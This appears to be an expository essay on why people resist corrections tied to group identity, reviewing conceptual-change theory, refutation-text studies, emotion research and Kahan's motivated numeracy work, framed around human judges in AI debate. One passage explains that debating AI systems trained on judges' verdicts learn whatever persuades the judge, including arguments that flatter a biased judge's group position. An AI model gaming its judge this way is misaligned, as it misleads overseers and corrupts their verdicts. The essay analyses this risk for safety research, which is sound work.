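# Why people resist correction when a misconception is tied to their identity, and what this means for judges of AI debate

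## Conceptual change, refutation and beliefs that mark a group

In educational psychology, a misconception is a false belief about how some part of the world works. Most misconceptions have no social meaning, but in some communities, denying that humans evolved or that human activity is warming the climate shows which church or party a person belongs to. An identity-linked misconception is a false belief whose acceptance or rejection signals membership of a group that the person values. Educators have long suspected that correction works less well on such beliefs, and psychologists have offered competing explanations. The question also matters to AI safety researchers because debate, a proposed method of training AI systems, depends on human judges who can recognise the better answer even when they do not like it.

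Two pupils sit in the same science class. One thinks that winter comes because the Earth has moved further from the Sun. ECR Hub's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Refutation Materials for Promoting Conceptual Change*, the description of a US research project, gives this error as an example of a misconception that persists. The true cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, which turns each hemisphere towards the Sun for half the year and away for the other half. When the teacher points out that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, the pupil may feel foolish for a moment, but nobody at home will mind if he changes his answer.

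The other pupil thinks that God created humans separately from the animals. Her parents, her friends at church and the adults who taught her to read scripture think so too. Many religious people see no conflict between their faith and evolution, but her congregation does. Accepting that humans descend from earlier primates would mean disagreeing with all of these people on a point they treat as part of the faith, and she might start to wonder what else they had got wrong. She would gain little, since nothing she does day to day depends on having the right account of human ancestry.

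### Four conditions for changing a concept

Both pupils need conceptual change, which means revising a belief that organises how a person explains a subject, rather than adding a fact. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), by Posner, Strike and colleagues, gives the classic account, which draws largely on the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had argued that scientists work from a core of central commitments and give them up only when those commitments keep generating problems they cannot solve and a rival looks able to solve them. Posner and his colleagues thought that learners behave in much the same way. Most of the time, a learner fits new information into existing concepts, which they call assimilation. Sometimes those concepts are inadequate and the learner has to replace or reorganise them, which they call accommodation.

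They name four conditions that an accommodation usually has to meet. First, the learner must be dissatisfied with the present idea, having collected enough unsolved puzzles to lose faith in it. Second, the new idea must be intelligible, so that the learner can form a coherent picture of what it claims. Third, it must look plausible, which means that it seems able to solve the problems the old idea could not and fits with what else the learner knows. Physicists before the twentieth century, for instance, were reluctant to accept the great age that geologists gave the Earth, because they had no theory of how the Sun could have produced energy for so long. Finally, the new idea must seem fruitful, or likely to open up questions beyond the original one.

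A good lesson can meet all four conditions for the first pupil in an afternoon. The Australian summer makes him dissatisfied with his old explanation, and a globe and a lamp make the earth's tilt intelligible and plausible. The tilt also explains why days lengthen in spring and why the Arctic has a midnight sun.

Correcting a misconception is often much harder than that, even where no group is involved. Posner and colleagues interviewed students and instructors from an introductory college physics course about Einstein's special theory of relativity. One student, told that two clocks would read different times, objected that time only goes at one rate. After reading the derivation, she kept her belief in absolute time and treated the result as a convention, like choosing where to set the zero of potential energy. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods shorten, but only because he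 took the shortening to be a trick of perception. He felt that the person at rest beside the rod had a little more right to say what was really happening to it. Belief in absolute time doesn't mark membership of a group. Some resistance arises because the evidence contradicts a central concept, and an explanation of identity-linked resistance has to account for whatever resistance remains after that.

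The same article lists ways a learner can respond to an anomaly without giving up the old concept. The learner can reject the theory behind the observation, dismiss the finding as irrelevant, keep it in a separate compartment ("Science doesn't have anything to do with the 'real' world") or reinterpret it until it fits. For an anomaly to cause dissatisfaction, the learner must understand why it is one, think it necessary to reconcile it with existing beliefs, care about consistency among those beliefs, and see attempts at reinterpretation fail. The second pupil can keep her old concept if any of these conditions is not met. She can doubt the methods for dating fossils, decide that bones have no bearing on the soul, keep one answer for school and another for church, or accept that species vary, but only within limits that God set.

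Posner and his co-authors treat learning as a rational activity. They grant that motives and feelings matter, but their subject is "what learning is, not what learning depends on", and none of their four conditions mentions what the learner would lose by changing their mind. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes how later theorists tried to fill that gap by treating dissatisfaction as partly social and motivational. On these accounts, a respected friend who changes position on climate change may prompt a person to consider evidence they would otherwise have ignored.

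### What a refutation text does

A refutation text is the simplest tool educators have built for correcting misconceptions. It states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a short example, which says that many people think the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary expository text would give only the fact about 1999.

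Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, connect the format to the 1982 conditions. The refutation provokes dissatisfaction, and the explanation supplies an alternative that the reader can follow and find plausible. A second theory, the Knowledge Revision Components framework of the psychologists Kendeou and O'Brien, explains the process in terms of memory. It assumes that nothing in long-term memory disappears, so a correction can't delete the old belief, but reading can reactivate it. When a text puts the misconception and the correction close together, both are active in working memory, where they compete and the reader can notice that they conflict. Revision succeeds to the extent that the correct account prevails and comes to mind more readily later. A text that never mentions the misconception may leave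 it inactive and unchallenged.

Refutation texts have a modest and fairly well established average benefit. In the newest meta-analysis, Danielson and colleagues pooled 76 studies, most of them using college students, with 10,265 participants in total. They compared refutation texts with texts that covered the same content without refuting anything. Readers of the refutation texts held more accurate beliefs afterwards by 0.37 standard deviations, and by 0.36 where the researchers could measure change from a pre-test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text ends up ahead of about 64 per cent of the comparison readers, rather than the 50 per cent expected if refutation made no difference. The earlier meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera, with 44 comparisons and 3,869 participants, found an effect of 0.41.

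The effect varies a good deal around this average. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in another study of the same kind could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, a range that includes no benefit and some harm. Across the seven studies that measured attitudes, the effect on them was 0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The benefit of refutation texts does not always last. Ferrero and colleagues tested 64 trainee teachers in the Basque Country on nine misconceptions about education. Each trainee read refutation texts on six and nothing on the other three. Belief in the refuted ideas dropped immediately after reading. Thirty days later it had returned to about its starting level, though it was still slightly below belief in the ideas they had read nothing about. The texts also had no reliable effect on whether the trainees intended to use teaching methods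 based on the misconceptions. Other studies have found longer-lasting effects, including one at six months, and Danielson and colleagues found no relation between the delay before testing and the size of the benefit across all the studies they pooled.

Danielson and colleagues expected refutation to work less well on controversial topics, such as evolution and climate change, than on topics such as tides, but they found no statistically significant difference. On tests after reading, the effect was 0.46 for controversial topics and 0.39 for the others. For change since the pre-test, the effects were 0.40 and 0.44 respectively. These results count against any simple claim that refutation fails on contested subjects, but they are weak evidence about identity. The researchers sorted texts by field, so their controversial category includes zoology and cognitive psychology as well as evolution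 and climate. They also did not measure whether readers belonged to a group with a position on the question, and a secular student reading about human ancestry has nothing to lose by accepting the correction. A 2026 conference abstract, *Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change*, still described the effectiveness of refutation texts on emotionally charged topics such as climate change as understudied.

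Danielson's team found no sign in the pooled studies of a widespread backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people more convinced of the misconception than before. Early writers feared this effect especially where a belief supports a person's worldview, and religious students learning about evolution were a standard example.

### Understanding, acceptance and the aims of reasoning

Many of the tests in this research ask readers to recall an explanation or choose the right option, and a reader can do both without believing the explanation. Such tests can show that a reader understands a theory, in the sense of being able to say what it claims, but not that she accepts it as true. The second pupil could write a faultless exam answer on natural selection without changing her view of human origins. Posner and colleagues had already recognized this difference. They call intelligibility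 necessary for accommodation but insufficient, and they end by asking whether science teaching can realistically produce accommodation or should settle for helping students make sense of new theories. They also observe that students who lack the standards of judgment that make a theory persuasive can accept it only because the book or the instructor says it is true.

In a 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave an influential explanation of why someone might understand a theory, see the evidence for it and still not accept it. She distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion they prefer.

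People think longer and in more complex ways when they have accuracy goals, which experimenters can induce by telling participants that a task is important or that they will have to defend their judgments. These goals weaken several kinds of bias, but only in people who have a suitable way of reasoning, consider it better than the alternatives and can use it at will. Directional goals affect which memories and beliefs come to mind as people search for reasons, and which rules of inference they apply to the evidence. For example, participants came to see themselves as more extraverted after experimenters led them to believe that extraversion was beneficial.

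Kunda also described a limit on this. People can reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that they themselves find believable. The pupil from the church could use an apparent gap in the fossil record, or a scientist who dissents. Whether she can reach the conclusion she wants depends in part on how many respectable-looking arguments are available to her.

### Debate between AI systems

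AI debate produces such arguments by design. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. That verdict is the training reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. But the reward reflects the truth only through the judge's verdict, so the debaters learn whatever persuades that judge. If the judge's group has a position on the question, one debater argues for the congenial answer, the one that fits the group's position, and gives the judge the justification that Kunda's limit requires, while the opponent tries to refute it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy,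 in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides without hearing an opponent.

### Four explanations of the resistance

Whether the opponent can succeed depends on why people like the second pupil resist. There are four main explanations, and more than one may hold for the same person. The emotional explanation is that a correction that threatens her sense of who she is makes her afraid or angry, and these feelings determine whether she engages with the argument. The group explanation is that she processes evidence, perhaps skilfully, to keep the beliefs that secure her standing among people she depends on. The trust explanation is that she weighs evidence sensibly enough but trusts her pastor and parents over scientists, whose competence or honesty she has learned to doubt. The knowledge explanation is that she has never had a clear account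 of how evolution works, or has never thought one through, and would change her view much as the first pupil did if she had.

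## The view that emotion and threat decide whether a learner engages

The emotional explanation began as an objection to the four conditions that Posner and his colleagues set out in 1982. In *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993) called this account "cold" because it treated learning as a matter of logic and evidence and left out what learners want. They took the word from a dispute about how scientists choose between theories. The cold view is that scientists use only logic and findings, while the hot view is that personal interests, motives and social circumstances also affect the choice. They accepted that logic and evidence often settle what natural scientists come to treat as core knowledge, but did not think classrooms work that way. They took the persistence of misconceptions as a sign that hot factors shape what pupils believe as well as how they learn.

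They mainly criticized the comparison between a learner and a scientist. Scientists belong to a community that expects them to care about coherent explanations, and most come to do so. Few school classes have such a norm. A pupil may mostly want to make friends, impress someone or finish the worksheet, and a rough idea of why winter comes is good enough for everyday life.

Pintrich and his co-authors also drew on the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who studied how people start and stop thinking about a question. In his terms, thinking "freezes" when a person stops testing ideas and discounts information that contradicts their beliefs, and it "unfreezes" when they look for new information and question those beliefs. Time pressure encourages freezing, while stressing the consequences of a mistake encourages people to keep looking. Someone with what Kunda called a directional goal keeps looking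 until they find the answer they want.

The article argued for research but reported none, and Pintrich and colleagues acknowledged that there was virtually no work on motivation and conceptual change to review. The factors they proposed were goals, interest, values and pupils' confidence in their own ability, so "hot" originally referred more to motivation than to emotion. They also quoted Strike and Posner, who had helped write the 1982 account and had conceded, a year before the article, that a theory of conceptual change needed to include motives and their social sources.

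### The Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model

Dole and Sinatra (1998), in *Reconceptualizing Change in the Cognitive Construction of Knowledge*, developed the complaint into a model. According to Lombardi, Sinatra and colleagues (2024), the 1993 article inspired them, and the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson suggested that they look at models of persuasion after he saw their first ideas at a conference. Persuasion researchers had found it useful to distinguish between times when people weigh a message's arguments and times when they go by a surface cue, such as whether they like the speaker.

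*Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model* is a chart of the steps, which the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) adapted from the 1998 article for people who teach or communicate science. The model begins with how strong and coherent the learner's existing conception is, and how committed the learner is to it. Motivation comes next. A learner may be dissatisfied with the old idea, find the topic personally relevant, feel some social pressure to think about it, or enjoy thinking hard. The learner also has to find the message comprehensible, coherent, plausible and compelling.

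Together these determine how deeply the learner engages. Strong conceptual change requires deep engagement, but a learner can think hard about a message and still keep the old idea. If the motivation or the message is inadequate, a peripheral cue such as a likeable speaker may still produce a weak change, but without such a cue the learner's idea stays the same.

Sinatra later called the move towards models of this kind a "warming trend". Researchers now use the term "warm conceptual change" for accounts that add motives and feelings but still give evidence and comprehension a large role.

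The model only partly fits the pupil from the church. Her belief is strong, it is consistent with much else she believes, and she is committed to it. But human origins are also highly relevant to her, and in this model personal relevance should increase engagement, so she should think about the lesson more carefully than a pupil who doesn't care. Under the model, she could do so and still keep her belief, but the model doesn't explain why someone with so much at stake would avoid the argument altogether.

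### Challenge or threat

In 2003, the educational psychologist Michele Gregoire proposed the Cognitive-Affective Model of Conceptual Change to explain why teachers resist reforms that contradict their beliefs about how to teach. She argued that people judge what a message means for them before they consider its merits, and that this judgment, or appraisal, determines how carefully they process the message.

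A mathematics teacher who has spent twenty years explaining rules and then setting exercises on them might hear at a training day that children learn more when they work out methods for themselves. If she believes she already teaches that way, she doesn't take the message as criticism. She feels fine, pays little attention and perhaps adds a group activity to next week's lesson. If she recognises that the speaker is criticising lessons like hers, she feels stress.

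How she responds depends on her resources. If she thinks she could teach in the new way, and has the time and support to learn how, she appraises the message as a challenge and works through the argument. She may still reject it, but this is the route that can lead to a real change of belief. If she doubts she could manage, she appraises the message as a threat, avoids thinking about it in detail, and falls back on a quick rule, such as "educational fashions come and go."

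On this account, some discomfort is necessary for change. *Applying a Cognitive-Affective Model of Conceptual Change to Professional Development* tested the model with teachers, using their essays, lesson plans, responses to teaching scenarios and classroom practice. Teachers changed their beliefs and practice when the reform message led them to a stress appraisal, and rejected the message when it did not. This supports the claim that a message has to implicate the self, but it does not show that confidence and support turn a threat into a challenge, which is the step that matters most for the pupil from the church. For her, the equivalent of the teacher's confidence would be believing that she could accept evolution and still keep her faith and her friends.

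### Feelings about knowledge and feelings about the self

To test these ideas, researchers had to specify which emotions they meant. Epistemic emotions, such as surprise at an unexpected fact or curiosity about the reason for it, arise from trying to know something. Pekrun, Vogl and colleagues, in *Measuring emotions during epistemic activities*, built scales for seven of them: surprise, curiosity, enjoyment, confusion, anxiety, frustration and boredom. They tried the scales on 438 university students in the United States, Canada and Germany who were learning from conflicting texts. Vogl (2020), in *Surprised curious confused*, focused on surprise, curiosity and confusion and contrasted them with achievement emotions, the feelings that come with success and failure.

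Other emotions concern the topic or the reader. Someone reading about vaccines may fear side effects, which is an emotion about the topic. Someone proud of their diet may feel insulted by an article that calls their views on food mistaken, which is an emotion about the self. A questionnaire does not always capture what an emotion is about. A reader may tick "frustrated" because the explanation is hard to follow or because she resents the correction.

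Pluto is an unusually clear example of a topic that learners have feelings about. Astronomers reclassified it as a dwarf planet in 2006, and many children were fond of it as a planet. In a 2013 study, Broughton, Sinatra and Nussbaum gave American fifth and sixth graders a refutation text on the reclassification and randomly assigned them either to reread it or to reread and discuss it. Children in both groups revised their ideas about what counts as a planet. Their emotions about the decision predicted their attitudes towards it.

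Pluto's status isn't a religious or political issue, so the children were attached to the planet and to what they had learned about it. The study suggests that people can dislike a correction even when they have no group to defend, and that they can still learn from it. It can't establish that the emotions caused the attitudes, because the researchers assigned children to discussion or solitary rereading, not to different emotions.

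### Genetically modified food and the dietary self

Trevors, Muis and colleagues (2016) come closest to testing the threat account on identity in *Identity and epistemic emotions during knowledge revision*. They asked 120 undergraduates about their dietary self-concept, meaning how far food formed part of how they saw themselves. One item was "I often think about the lasting effects of the foods I eat" (quoted in Fradera, 2016, *Why is it so hard to persuade people with facts?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society). The researchers then randomly assigned each student to read either a refutation text or an expository text about genetically modified food. Afterwards the students reported their emotions and completed measures of knowledge and attitudes.

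Students with a stronger dietary self-concept reported more confusion, anxiety and frustration, but only if they had read the refutation text. These emotions statistically accounted for part of the relation between self-concept and both knowledge and attitudes after reading. Fradera reports that students high in dietary purity who read the refutation text ended up more opposed to genetically modified food than the comparison group.

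The results for knowledge were much weaker. When the researchers tested whether a concern for purity had disrupted learning, Fradera reports, they found no evidence that it had. Negative emotions went with slightly lower scores on a short quiz, but students at every level of dietary purity did about equally badly. This may look inconsistent with the mediation result, but both can be true. In a simple mediation analysis,

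total effect = direct effect + indirect effect,

where the indirect effect is the part that runs through the proposed mediator, in this case negative emotion. An indirect effect can be detectable when the total is close to zero, because a direct effect runs the other way or because the total is too noisy to measure well. So the study gives some reason to think that emotion is part of the pattern, but little reason to think that readers who cared about pure food learned less. Where they differed more clearly was in attitude. That resembles the gap between understanding a theory and accepting it, although an attitude to genetically modified food is partly a preference about what to eat and is not the same as accepting a factual claim.

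Dietary purity is also a poor proxy for membership of a church or party. A student can think about food a great deal without belonging to any group that rejects genetic modification, and she may be able to change her mind without any of her friends objecting. The result concerns corrections that affect a person's self-image, which is only one part of an identity-linked misconception.

Trevors (2022), in *The Roles of Identity Conflict, Emotion, and Threat in Learning*, chose participants for their likely views on vaccination or immigration. They read refutation texts, then rated how far the texts conflicted with their identity, how threatened they felt, and 14 emotions they remembered having while they read. Pekrun (2022), in *Emotions in Reading and Learning*, summarises the results. Participants who reported greater identity conflict also reported higher levels of seven negative emotions,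 and more surprise, curiosity and confusion. Some of these emotions usually accompany interest, so these readers did not simply disengage.

### Emotion sentence by sentence

Most of these studies ask people how they felt after they have finished reading, when memory and the outcome of the reading can affect their answers. Jheng, Catrysse and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, tried to avoid this problem by asking readers to choose an emoji for every sentence. They recruited 56 adults, with an average age of 40, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants read short stories about common vaccine misconceptions. In one, Brandon says he needn't get vaccinated because he can rely on other people's vaccines, and Nicole tells him this isn't true and explains why. The refutations came in neutral,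 positive and negative emotional versions. A comparison version left out both the misconception and the correction.

Readers of all three kinds of refutation text gave better explanations afterwards than readers of the comparison texts. The advantage was 1.40 units on the researchers' measure for the neutral version, 1.05 for the negative and 1.00 for the positive, and the three did not differ reliably. The refutation texts made no detectable difference on true-or-false questions, perhaps because many people already knew the answers from hearing so much about vaccines during the pandemic.

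The researchers then looked at the emotions people reported at the sentence near the end of each story that gives the correct conclusion. People who reported a negative emotion there scored 0.84 units lower on the explanation questions than people who reported a positive one. This difference was more than half the benefit of refutation in the same analysis, where scores were 1.43 units higher with neutral refutation than with no refutation. This is the most direct evidence that feelings at the moment of correction are associated with failure to revise.

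Across this research, surprise is the most consistent sign that a reader will revise. In *Here's Hoping It's not Just Text Structure* (Jacobson, Thacker and Sinatra, 2022), 294 people online each read one of three refutation texts on genetically modified food. Among those who became more accurate, surprise and hope helped account statistically for the revision. About a fifth became less accurate, and they reported more anger and confusion than the readers who improved. Some of them may only have guessed differently the second time, so the figure does not measure how often corrections backfire. Jheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which surprise predicted better knowledge after reading and hopelessness predicted worse.

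In the vaccine study, the positive stories made readers more curious than the neutral refutations did, but not better at explaining the facts afterwards. Confusion was associated with failure in the study by Jacobson and colleagues, and Trevors and colleagues counted it as a negative emotion in 2016. But a reader who notices the conflict that a refutation text sets up may well be confused for a while, and whether that confusion helps or harms probably depends on whether the text resolves it.

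### Whether the emotion causes the resistance

These findings fit the view that emotion decides whether people engage, but they also fit the view that people feel bad about reading a text because they disagree with it. In that case, a reader who finds the case for vaccines unconvincing is annoyed by its conclusion and later explains it poorly, but the annoyance doesn't cause the poor explanation. Jheng and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that negative emotion may arise when the correct information is not yet strong enough to outweigh the misconception, in which case the emotion is a symptom of a failing revision.

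Mediation analysis does not settle the direction of causation. In the study of genetically modified food, the researchers randomly assigned the texts, but not how much people cared about food purity or how anxious they felt. People who care about purity may have started out more hostile to genetic modification, which could explain both their feelings and their later attitudes. Variables other than emotion can also fit the role of mediator. *The Mediating Roles of Attitudes and Epistemic Beliefs in Knowledge Revision* (Vivian, 2018), a McGill University thesis, also used 120 undergraduates and a refutation or expository text on genetically modified food. It found that attitudes and beliefs about the nature of knowledge mediated the link between what students believed before and how far they revised it. *Main and moderator effects of refutation on task value*, by Muis, Sinatra and colleagues,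 again concerns 120 undergraduates and the same topic, with several of the same researchers. These may well be the same students, so it would be unsafe to count the three works as independent confirmations.

Emotions can also result from learning. *Modifying Knowledge, Emotions, and Attitudes Regarding Genetically Modified Foods* (2016), a study of 322 college students, used a refutation text meant to change emotions as well as knowledge and attitudes. If understanding genetic modification better makes people less anxious about it, we would expect calmer people to be more accurate even if calm did not help them learn.

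The best way to separate these possibilities is to change the emotion and see whether learning changes with it. The vaccine stories partly did this. The negative versions made readers more anxious and frustrated than the neutral refutations did, but readers explained the facts about as well after either. The stories came from an earlier experiment by Trevors and Kendeou, which had a similar result with undergraduates. Those students also read the correct conclusion faster in the negative versions than in the positive versions or the comparison texts. This counts against the idea that negative feeling by itself blocks revision, though the newer study had only 56 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

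Defenders of the emotional account can fairly reply that a sad or alarming story about Brandon does not threaten the reader's sense of who she is, and that Gregoire never claimed all unpleasant feeling does harm. In her model, stress can lead to careful thought when people feel able to cope. But if stress can explain both change and resistance, researchers can test the model only if they measure the appraisal before they know the outcome, or alter people's confidence and support while keeping the message the same.

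They can also point to the comparison between texts in the 2016 study. Both texts presented science about genetically modified food, but dietary self-concept predicted negative emotion only in the refutation group. If those feelings came only from disliking the facts, the expository text should have provoked some of them too. Telling readers they are wrong seems to have an effect beyond that of giving them information they may not welcome. The experiment doesn't rule out that readers of the expository text never noticed the conflict with their beliefs, and so had no disagreement to feel bad about. The contrast is still the strongest evidence for the threat account in this group of studies.

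The objection that the samples are mostly students is weaker now that the vaccine study and the study by Jacobson and colleagues have used adults online. A more serious problem is that few of the experiments measure what a reader's group believes. Jheng and colleagues included a scale of vaccine hesitancy but left it out of the analysis because participants answered it after reading the corrections. They also tested knowledge immediately, so the results don't show whether a reader who was upset at the time accepts the correction later.

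Advice to teachers goes beyond this evidence. Fradera suggests describing natural processes such as cross-pollination before pointing out that they conflict with readers' views of genetic modification, so that readers take in the information before they feel threatened. NCSE advises teachers to stay friendly, look for common ground and make clear that a lesson does not aim to change anyone's religion or politics. Both suggestions are sensible if threat stops people listening. A direct test would reduce the threat without changing the argument. Self-affirmation exercises attempt this by having people reflect on something else they value.

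Even a successful test of that kind would explain only part of the resistance. In *Conceptual Change in Science Teaching and Learning*, Nadelson, Heddy and colleagues propose a later model in which learners can leave the process at several points or slip back to an earlier one. Culture and society matter in this model, as well as attitude. It better accounts for a pupil who engages with the lesson on Monday and returns to her old belief after church on Sunday. Her feelings about the lesson may decide whether she listens, but they don't explain why a pupil would listen calmly, follow every step and still reject the conclusion.

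## The view that reasoning protects membership of a group

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, argued that someone who follows an argument calmly and still rejects its conclusion may be acting in her own interest. He calls this identity-protective cognition, which means processing evidence to keep the beliefs that secure one's standing in a group. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasoning behind this view.

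Suppose a plumber lives in a town where almost everyone thinks scientists have exaggerated global warming. His vote, his driving and his opinions have too little effect on the climate to change the risk to himself or anyone else, so being wrong about the science does him no harm. But if his neighbours think he agrees with the scientists, some may stop trusting him, others may avoid him, and he may lose work.

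Kahan and his co-authors give no formula, but the comparison is easy to write down. Accepting the evidence pays the plumber only if

p × H > S,

where H is what he would gain if the country acted on climate change, p is the chance that his own opinion makes the difference, and S is the standing he would lose. If he values H at a million dollars and p is one in a hundred million, the left side comes to one cent. Almost any loss of standing outweighs it.

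People can protect their place in a group without working out which beliefs would threaten it. Kahan and colleagues describe identity-protective cognition as a kind of psychological self-defence that steers people away from beliefs that could alienate those they depend on. They call it "expressive rationality" because a person's position on climate change shows others what he stands for, which benefits him.

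It is rational for the plumber to believe what his group believes, but harmful when everyone does the same. Each side keeps its own version of the facts, and the country cannot settle on policies that would protect everyone. No one can fix this by changing his own mind, since he would hurt his standing in his group and the policy would stay the same. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal and together they ruin the pasture.

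One weakness in the argument is that the plumber could accept the science and keep quiet about it, since his neighbours can punish only what he says or does. A defender might answer that hiding an opinion for years is tiring and risky, and that a man who sincerely agrees with his neighbours has nothing to hide. The objection still matters for surveys, where people may give their group's answer without fully believing it.

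Kahan did not think that people treat most facts this way. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and people of all abilities usually reach beliefs that fit the evidence on such questions. They divide only when a position comes to signal membership in a group. Kahan calls identity-protective cognition in disputes about risk "cultural cognition". To study it, he and his colleagues usually classified people by their values instead of their party. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members. People with hierarchical and individualist values tend to doubt environmental dangers, while egalitarian communitarians tend to take them seriously. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, Kahan explained that egalitarians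 are often uneasy about markets because they blame markets for social inequality. These values also seem to affect whom people accept as an expert, which is relevant to the trust explanation.

### The prediction about skill

Kahan and colleagues contrast their account with a more familiar one, which they call the science comprehension thesis. On that view, people disagree about climate change or nuclear waste because they understand little science and rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which is biased towards vivid examples and existing beliefs. If so, people who are good with numbers and inclined to check their first impressions should hold views closer to the evidence, and so to each other's, whatever their politics.

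Identity-protective cognition leads to the opposite prediction. Finding out what one's group thinks takes no scientific skill, so even people who know little science can end up with the group's belief. People who know more have just as much to lose by disagreeing with their friends, and they are better equipped to avoid disagreeing. They can find the weak point in an unwelcome study, or follow a difficult argument that supports their own side. Kunda's limit, that people can reach only the conclusions they can justify to themselves, restricts them less. The two sides should therefore be furthest apart among the most skilled people. Kahan's view implies that the pupil from the church will be harder to persuade if she is the best scientist in her class.

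### Science literacy and the climate

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports the first well-known test, a survey of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated how serious a risk climate change posed, and answered questions that tested their knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were, on average, slightly less worried about climate change. If ignorance explained the lack of concern, they should have been more worried.

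That average combined two opposite trends. Concern rose a little with skill among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the most skilled respondents were the most divided. Braman, Kahan and their co-authors attributed this to a conflict between each person's interest in agreeing with those close to them and everyone's interest in using the best science. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist who commented on the study for Science News, suggested how skill might increase the division. He said that some of the most science-literate critics listen to experts only to come up with counterarguments.

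Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff looked for the same pattern on other topics in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017). They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Views on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, while views on climate change varied with politics alone. On all four topics, people with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart. They found little division of this kind on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which supports Kahan's claim that only certain facts become badges of group membership.

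Surveys like these cannot show that skilled people interpret evidence with more bias. Someone who follows science closely may also follow politics closely, and so know their party's positions better. Two well-read people may also have read different things. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to give everyone the same evidence and see how they interpret it.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

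The 2017 paper by Kahan and colleagues reports an experiment of this kind, which they ran online in the spring of 2013 with 1,111 American adults. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had supposedly given it to one group of patients and not to another, and had counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reproduce the numbers:

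| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not.

The cream made recovery less likely. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (83.6 per cent) who went without. Most people's first impression is that the cream works, because nearly three times as many users got better as got worse, or because 223 users got better compared with only 107 non-users. The first comparison leaves out the patients who went without the cream, so it cannot show whether the users would have recovered anyway. The second overlooks the fact that many more patients used the cream than went without it.

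For other participants, the researchers swapped the two column headings, so the same numbers showed a cream that worked but seemed harmful at first glance.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a story about cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns now showed how many cities had a fall in crime and how many had a rise. In one version, 223 was the number of cities with a ban where crime had risen. Crime rose in a smaller proportion of cities with a ban than of cities without one in this version, although at first glance the ban seems to have increased crime.

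Kahan predicts that numeracy will help people when the correct answer is one they like and do little for them when it isn't. At first glance, a conservative who opposes gun control sees the answer he expected and has no reason to look further. A liberal dislikes that answer and looks again. If she is good with numbers, she works out the proportions and finds that the data support her after all. When the headings are swapped, the conservative is the one who looks again.

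The results fitted this view closely. The task was hard, and 59 per cent of all participants got it wrong. In the skin cream versions, people with higher numeracy did better whatever their politics. Among the most numerate tenth, three-quarters answered the skin cream versions correctly, compared with only 57 per cent for the gun versions.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly with those who had answered seven. When the gun data supported their own side's view, the more numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than the less numerate ones to read the table correctly, and the more numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the data contradicted their side's view, the advantage shrank to 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from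 zero. Overall, people were more likely to get the correct answer when it fit their politics, by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate.

Less numerate participants did worse than more numerate ones even when their party's answer was correct, so participants had not simply given their party's answer without looking at the numbers.

The central estimate was imprecise, however. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way, so the data were compatible with skill adding anywhere from 4 to 36 points to the bias. The researchers were also surprised that people were on average 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many participants on both sides already expected a ban to fail. If so, both their politics and their expectations about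 guns affected their answers.

Kahan concluded from the experiment that if skill makes partisans more divided, teaching people more science and statistics will not end disputes about climate change. Such teaching is valuable for other reasons, but the only remedy for these disputes would be to stop positions on questions of fact from becoming signs of group membership.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

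The finding, known as motivated numeracy, became influential well beyond psychology. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, philosophers who study beliefs that resist evidence have drawn on it, but such results "do not seem to replicate all that easily".

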